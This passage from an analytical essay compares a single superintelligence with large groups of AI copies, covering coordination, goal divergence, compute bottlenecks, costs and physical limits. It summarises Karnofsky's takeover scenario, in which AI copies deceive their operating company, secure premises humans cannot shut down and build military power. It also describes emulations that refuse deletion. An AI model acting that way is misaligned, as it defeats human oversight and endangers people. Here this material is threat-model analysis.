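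Encryption offers another way, which Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues proposed in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (2022). It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it:

1. The checker encrypts the first player's question and sends it to the single prover.
2. The prover works out the first player's answer in encrypted form and returns it.
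3. The checker then sends the second player's question without encryption.
4. The prover answers as the second player.
5. The checker decrypts the first answer and compares the two.

The prover gives its first answer before seeing the second question, and its second without knowing what the first question was. This order matters because an older method sent both encrypted questions at once, and with some encryption schemes a prover could coordinate its answers in ways that two isolated players could not. *Bounding the Quantum Value of Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Natarajan and Zhang, 2023) showed that the newer method limits a single quantum prover to a win rate of about 85% in the game with 0s and 1s, the same limit as for two entangled players.

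So one process with one memory can sometimes replace two isolated minds. This works only if the prover can't break the encryption. A superhuman mind might find weaknesses that humans have missed, so a cautious checker would prefer two physically separated minds.

### Planning for separate minds

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) compared how hard it is to find the best plan for one agent and for several, such as two robots pushing a box, when each agent sees only part of its situation. The plan must specify in advance what each agent should do after every possible series of observations. This problem is among the hardest in PSPACE for one agent, and among the hardest in NEXP for two or more agents that share a goal but not their observations.

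Their proof closely resembles the questions about chemicals. Each agent sees a random position on an enormous grid and must choose a tile for it without knowing what the other saw. The tiles must be the same if the positions are the same, and must fit together if the positions are adjacent. The agents can be sure of success only if both follow one consistent pattern for the whole grid, which may be very hard to find. A single agent that saw both positions would need only two suitable tiles. So isolating the agents, which lets a checker catch liars, also makes it harder for honest agents to work together.

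Bernstein and colleagues conclude that no method can solve every case of the group problem in time that grows as a fixed power of its size. They expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, whereas known methods for one agent take exponential time. These results concern perfect plans in the worst case, and a good approximation may be much easier to find. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) also identifies an easier version, in which the agents don't affect one another's situations or observations, and their combined observations reveal the whole situation. This version is in NP, which means that every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A thousand minds are close to this case if they examine separate molecules, but not if they run one factory together.

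If the agents could share everything they saw instantly and without using any resources, they would face the same problem as a single agent. The extra difficulty therefore comes from limited communication, and digital minds would face less of it the more they could tell one another.

### Pairs, hierarchies and markets

A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand members form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form 1,999,000, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of possible conversations. If every pair in a group of a thousand talked for one minute a day, each member would spend nearly 17 hours a day talking.

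Human organisations avoid this with hierarchies. If each manager can direct ten others, a million workers need six levels of managers, and five of those levels stand between a worker and the top. If managers at each of the five levels pass on 90% of what matters in the reports they receive, only 59% reaches the top. If each manager could direct a thousand others, two levels would be enough. Only one would stand between a worker and the top, so 90% would get through.

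Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to coordinate more easily than human organisations. People exchange information slowly, which limits how much their organisations can centralise and often forces them into deep hierarchies. AI systems could exchange far more information, and their aims might coincide closely, especially if they were all copies of one agent. An AI chief executive might almost literally be able to talk to every employee. A human manager has to explain a plan to deputies, who may misunderstand it, whereas an AI director could copy itself, memories included, so that each copy started out knowing everything the director knew at that moment.

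This is a reasonable forecast, but no one has tested it on a group of very able minds. Even with faster links, the director still has to think about what it receives. If each of a million members sends a report that takes a minute to consider, one mind needs 694 days to get through them, and a director running a thousand times faster needs about 17 hours. The director could divide the reports among a thousand copies of itself, but the copies would then have to combine what they learned, which brings back some of the original problem.

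A market needs less central thinking. Suppose a thousand instances share a limited supply of computing time, and each bids what an extra hour would be worth to its part of the project. The time goes to the highest bidders, and no one needs to know everyone else's plans. Genewein and colleagues mention auctions and price signals as ways to coordinate vast numbers of AI agents, possibly with results that no participant fully understands. They think it is more useful to ask which situations will lead to markets and which to central direction than to ask which will win. Prices suit work where each part can judge its own needs, but they suit the factory less well if a small change in one step can ruin the next.

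### Whether copies want the same things

Both central direction and honest bidding are easier if the members share a goal. Bostrom's 2014 book lists goal coordination as an advantage of digital minds. Large human groups can rarely achieve complete unity of purpose, which makes them inefficient. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this inefficiency.

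Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives an evolutionary argument for expecting such groups. It considers emulations, programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do almost any human job. People could copy them cheaply, and the copies would then diverge and deal with one another. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He compares these groups to social insects in the announcement of a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010).

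Suppose two companies each run a thousand emulations. In the first, emulations that have finished their tasks let the company delete them and use their hardware for copies of better workers. In the second, every emulation refuses to be deleted. The first company can reassign its hardware as its needs change, so it should grow faster, and its owners can keep copying the members that cooperate best. In their LessWrong summary of Shulman's paper, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attribute most of the advantages to how easily minds can be copied and useful traits preserved. Shulman thinks that the abilities and internal coordination of superorganisms could make them more likely to override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems.

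Robin Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* treats Shulman's paper as support for the view that a single, well-integrated mind will soon rule the world. But the same selection pressures could divide a group. An emulation that gained hardware for its own copies at the others' expense would multiply within the group even if this made the group weaker. Whether selection produces loyalty depends on whether competition between groups is stronger than competition within them, and on how well each group can detect disloyal members.

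Identical minds in different positions can also want different things if their goals are indexical. If two copies each want "my project" to succeed, and one is studying the liver and the other the kidneys, they will compete for the last free rack. Hammond and colleagues count agents as having the same objective only if they agree on which outcome is best. If both copies instead want the medicine approved, they have no reason to compete. They may still disagree about which project needs the rack more, but they can settle that by sharing evidence.

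Copying a mind guarantees shared aims only if its goals don't refer to itself and the copies keep those goals as they learn different things. Correcting a group whose aims have drifted may also be hard. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo notes that when a group works on one task, developers may be unable to tell which member deserves credit for the result. If one member's early attempts to learn a useful skill disrupt the others, the group's reward falls and training teaches that member to stop.

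### When a group does less than one member

Members with exactly the same goal can still fail to act together, as the two instances choosing a manufacturing method could. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and illustrate it with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. Either convention works when everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in only 2 of 40.

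Forty simulations with models trained to disagree are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. If members have the same preferences, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it, since no one has a reason to lie or deviate. Problems should remain where there is no time to talk, which could include most decisions for minds that think a million times faster than people and are on different continents.

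Greater ability is less likely to end conflict, in which members with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for everyone. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which AI agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced preserved the resource only 54% of the time. More capable agents might be better at finding and monitoring agreements, but they might also be better at exploiting one another, and they would still be tempted to take more than their share.

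Conflict can leave a group worse off than one member working alone. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres of living cells for making the medicine, and the cells double overnight until the tank is full. One mind can take 50 litres every day. If two minds with rival projects share the tank, each may fear that the other will empty it, and they may both take 50 litres on the first day. No cells are then left to regrow, whereas either mind alone could have supplied the whole trial.

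A group's size can also be a handicap even when its members agree completely. If a plan depends on secrecy and each member has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, one member keeps the secret 99.9% of the time, but a thousand members keep it only about 37% of the time. If a decision needs everyone's consent, one member who is out of contact can block it.

The group's guaranteed advantage in the member comparison therefore depends on the other members not interfering. A director can ensure this for instances it can pause. It is much harder to ensure if the members have their own goals, money and machines, because a member may refuse to stand aside if it expects to lose by doing so.

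## How resources, speed and physical reach change the comparison

Even a thousand minds that agree perfectly would need laboratories, patients and a factory to make the medicine, and doubling the number of minds without adding any of these might achieve very little. Money, computing power, running speed, machines and locations are non-cognitive advantages, because an agent can have more of them without thinking any better. Extra minds often come with more of these advantages, so it is easy to credit the minds with results that came from the advantages.

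### Thought and means as complements

Two inputs are complements when having more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the amount of equipment, each starting at 1, and suppose that

output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

This describes a project in which each result takes half a day of thinking and then half a day in the laboratory.

| Thinking (L) | Equipment (K) | Output |
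|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a project takes half a day of thinking and half a day in the laboratory. A thousand times as much thinking doesn't quite double the output, because the laboratory time remains, as the serial part of a job does under Amdahl's law. Ten times as much equipment then raises output about tenfold, because equipment has become the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the result. This holds whether the extra thinking comes from more minds or from one mind that thinks faster or better. A group and a fast mind that share a busy laboratory will therefore do about equally well.

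Other pairs of inputs can replace each other more easily. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the formula above. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much thinking increases. If σ is 1 and the inputs have equal weight, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 32.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power for experiments. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58. At that value, a thousandfold increase in research labour would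 multiply research effort by about 330.

But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their scale needed more and more computing. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

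The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year, based on a press report of OpenAI's ratio in 2024. The assumption doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the lower estimate. The higher estimate also depends on the method used. When they calculated the price of computing differently, it fell to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1 but too close to tell which side the true value is on.

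### Number, speed or quality

A developer with spare computing power can run more copies of a model, run it faster or train a better one. The best choice depends partly on how much each copy's work costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord (2025) used a METR chart to calculate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace, on software tasks that they complete with a 50% success rate. At their most economical, the 2025 models he examined cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, against about $120 for a human engineer.

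Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Ord suspects that the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high, but every model in the chart showed diminishing returns.

These figures suggest that extra copies are a good use of computing when a long task can be split into short ones and each result can be checked. One attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, and one attempt at a 45-minute task costs about $10. If a developer can split the long task into three short ones and check each result, each part needs two attempts on average, so the whole job costs about $60. Doing it in one piece also takes two attempts on average, but costs $480. If the work can't be split, the developer has to pay the higher price or find a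 better model.

Spending is therefore a poor guide to the size of an AI workforce. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At Ord's most economical rates for 2025 models, $600 would have bought between 15 and 1,500 hours of work.

The same money also buys more copies every year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. They add that more advanced models may need much more computing, and competitors may have to use them.

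#### What a better mind is worth in copies

Cunningham and colleagues measure the labour of AI researchers as the number of copies multiplied by a factor that grows with capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Earlier estimates of how well extra training substitutes for extra computing during use imply that each additional point on the index is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one.

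This conversion is rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. It also assumes that enough weaker copies can always match a stronger one, which the example of the ten thousand physicists gives reason to doubt.

Training a better model is a one-off cost, while each copy adds to the cost of running it. A developer who runs a million copies can spread the training cost across them instead of having to justify it by the work of one mind. Whoever can afford to train an excellent mind can usually afford to copy it, so the practical choice is rarely between one excellent mind and many ordinary ones.

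Better minds can also raise the limit on what extra copies achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which gets more AI research out of the same chips, much like adding copies, from greater capability, which reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so those left to humans can limit overall progress.

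Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and people concentrate on whatever AI can't do. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies make research at most four times faster, because people have half as many tasks to do and twice as much time for each. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. A more capable model can raise these limits, but more copies can't. Like the paper's model, this calculation leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so the true limits could be lower.

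### While an experiment runs

During a medicine's two-year trial, a fast mind can write the application to the regulator and design the factory, but then it has to wait for the results.

The choice of experiments matters more. Suppose each candidate medicine has a 10% chance of passing its trial, and each trial takes two years. If the trials run one after another, the first success takes 20 years on average.

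| Chance that a candidate passes | Trials at the same time | Average time until a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 20 years |
| 50% | 1 | 4 years |
| 10% | 10 | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 10 | 2 years |

A mind that understood the disease well enough to raise the chance to 50% would save 16 years. Running ten trials at once would save slightly more, even with no better understanding of the disease. The trials would need ten times as many patients, doctors and doses, but not ten times as many minds. A thousand extra minds would help only if they helped choose better candidates or found a way to run more trials.

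Computing can sometimes replace an experiment. An accurate simulation of the human liver would let a drug developer reject some candidates without a trial. But building the simulation would require measurements of real bodies.

### Attending to many places at once

Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI could control a swarm of robots spread over long distances. Whether running such a swarm takes one mind or many depends on how much attention the robots need and how quickly they need it.

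Imagine 9,000 laboratory robots. Each has a question about once a minute, and an answer takes an average of six seconds of thought at human speed. This is enough work to occupy 900 minds, so a developer might provide a thousand minds at human speed, or one that runs a thousand times faster. In either case, they would be busy 90% of the time. If questions arrive at random and vary randomly in difficulty, queueing theory gives the average time a robot waits for its answer:

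- 0.06 seconds from the single fast mind
- about 6 seconds from the thousand minds if any of them can take the next question
- about 60 seconds if each mind looks after its own nine robots.

The fast mind does best because it can apply all its speed to one question at a time. Minds with their own robots do worst because some have a queue of questions while others are idle. They might make up for this by knowing their robots better, if the fast mind can't quickly recall each robot's history.

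The calculation leaves out distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a mind can receive a signal and answer it within 10 milliseconds only if the machine is less than 1,000 kilometres away.

| Time allowed for a question and its answer | Greatest distance | Fewest locations needed to cover the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 20,000 km | 1 |
| 100 milliseconds | 10,000 km | 2 |
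| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | More than 160 |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | More than 16,000 |

These figures assume direct cables and exclude thinking time. Even so, one location can serve the whole planet for tasks that tolerate a delay of a fifth of a second, including conversation and most laboratory work.

Shorter deadlines require some control at the site, but a simple controller can be enough, for example to stop a robot arm before it hits someone. A site needs its own superhuman mind only when decisions there are both urgent and difficult, or when the site has to keep operating after losing its connection. A chemical plant where unfamiliar reactions can run out of control might need one, but a warehouse probably doesn't.

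Access can matter more than attention. In the example of the thousand hospitals, a million copies in a data centre can't recruit patients without connections to the hospitals.

### Two scenarios built on number

The best-known argument that number alone could be dangerous comes from Holden Karnofsky. In 2022 he described a world in which no AI is smarter than a person, but AI systems cooperate to overpower humanity. The scenario starts around 2036, with a system that can do anything a person can do by working remotely. It draws on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training the system takes about 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computers that trained the system could run

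10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million copies

for a year. Karnofsky puts such a workforce at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it. They would also need premises that humans couldn't shut down. He suggests that they could get these through human allies, or by deceiving the company that runs them, and then build up military strength from there.

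The number of copies depends heavily on how much each one costs to run. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting, far more than the scenario would suggest for a human-level system. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, there would be 320,000 copies, still far more than the staff of any leading AI developer. If costs fell fourfold each year, the number would return to its original level in about five years. An expensive model may also use much of its computing to explore many lines of thought in parallel, which is hard to distinguish from running many copies.

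It may also be hard to put so many workers to use. A manager who suddenly gained a million employees would have to decide what each should do and who should supervise them. Inventions earn little until someone manufactures, tests and sells them, often after waiting for a regulator's approval. AI managers could solve the organisational problem, and companies might have years to adapt if AI improved gradually. Laboratories and factories would still be in short supply, so the copies would probably have the most effect at first in fields like software and finance, where work needs few physical resources.

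In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei combines number with ability and speed. He asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants appears around 2027, that each is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one that humans take (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei thinks this could be the most serious threat to national security in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026).

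Most of the thinking in this scenario comes from the number of minds. One genius at ten times human speed would do ten years of outstanding work in a year, no more than a small research institute might do. Fifty million of them would do 500 million years of work. A single mind would have to run 500 million times faster than a person to match that, and Sandberg estimates that its hardware would have to fit within six centimetres to avoid delays. Unless engineers can build such a machine, only a group can do this much thinking in a year.

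The later steps depend less on number.

| Step | What more minds add | Whether speed could replace them | What access it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think as much as a whole country | Most of the capacity | Only as far as the hardware allows | Computing power |
| Earn money for expansion | More work to sell | Largely | Customers and bank accounts |
| Win over many people | More conversations at once | Largely | Ways to contact people, and their trust |
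| Secure premises | Little, since one site may do | Little | Property, allies or a government |
| Build machines | Better designs | Little | Factories and materials |
| Act in many places at once | Local decisions where signals are too slow | Where connections are fast enough | Machines or running systems in each place |

Access depends partly on thought, because a capable mind can sometimes persuade people to grant it. A group of minds can ask more people, which raises the chance that someone agrees, but one fast mind could also ask many people. In both cases, anyone who refused could raise the alarm. A government in an arms race might grant access without any persuasion, by putting AI systems in protected sites with their own power supply.

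### How fast thinking and machines could grow

Both scenarios become much more dangerous if AI systems can improve themselves or expand their own resources. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × 6.5 > 1.

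The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. Each extra point on the capabilities index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain in engineers' productivity at no more than about 9% for each point that a model improves. In early 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive at all. Since then, Anthropic's models have improved by 16 points and its engineers have reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is equivalent to a compound gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

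*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites higher estimates of the return to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. A value above 1 means that fully automated research would accelerate if nothing held it back. The review finds the evidence on whether computing power would hold it back mixed, as Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results suggest.

Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check the results, such as in making programs run faster. This could cause a burst of progress that stops when the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter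 Interconnects, similarly predicts that the more agents and computing a company applies to one problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated.

Wider automation could remove some of these bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field help research in others and growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the more useful finding is that bottlenecks in the model did not prevent very fast growth if automation spread quickly enough to other tasks.

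Robot production is currently growing from a small base. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. If the trend continued, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it. Total production of robots of all kinds has doubled only about every three years.

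Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that pace, a tenfold increase in equipment takes a little over three years and a thousandfold increase takes about ten. Developers could copy minds much faster if they had the chips. In the complements example, output is about twice the amount of equipment once thinking is plentiful, so output would also double every year. More minds could speed this up only by improving how machines make other machines, for example by designing joints that don't need the scarce gearboxes.

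### Limits that more minds can't remove

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any superintelligence, some of which concern total resources. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a piece of information, and Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given amount of matter can compute. A thousand minds that share a power station therefore face the same limit as one mind that uses all the station's electricity. The laws of physics also rule out some arrangements of matter, and producing the arrangements that are possible takes time, energy and materials.

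Other limits come from the available data. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about ten days. Extra minds studying the old measurements could not make up for the missing precision, just as they could not find a side effect that the medical data never recorded.

Genewein and colleagues point out that knowing these limits doesn't tell us whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular thing, such as curing ageing. A cure might be well within the limits, or it might require more knowledge of individual cells than any instrument can collect. When a group and a single mind have equal resources, most of the limits restrict both equally and so don't affect the comparison. The speed of light is an exception because it gives minds already on site an advantage over a central one.
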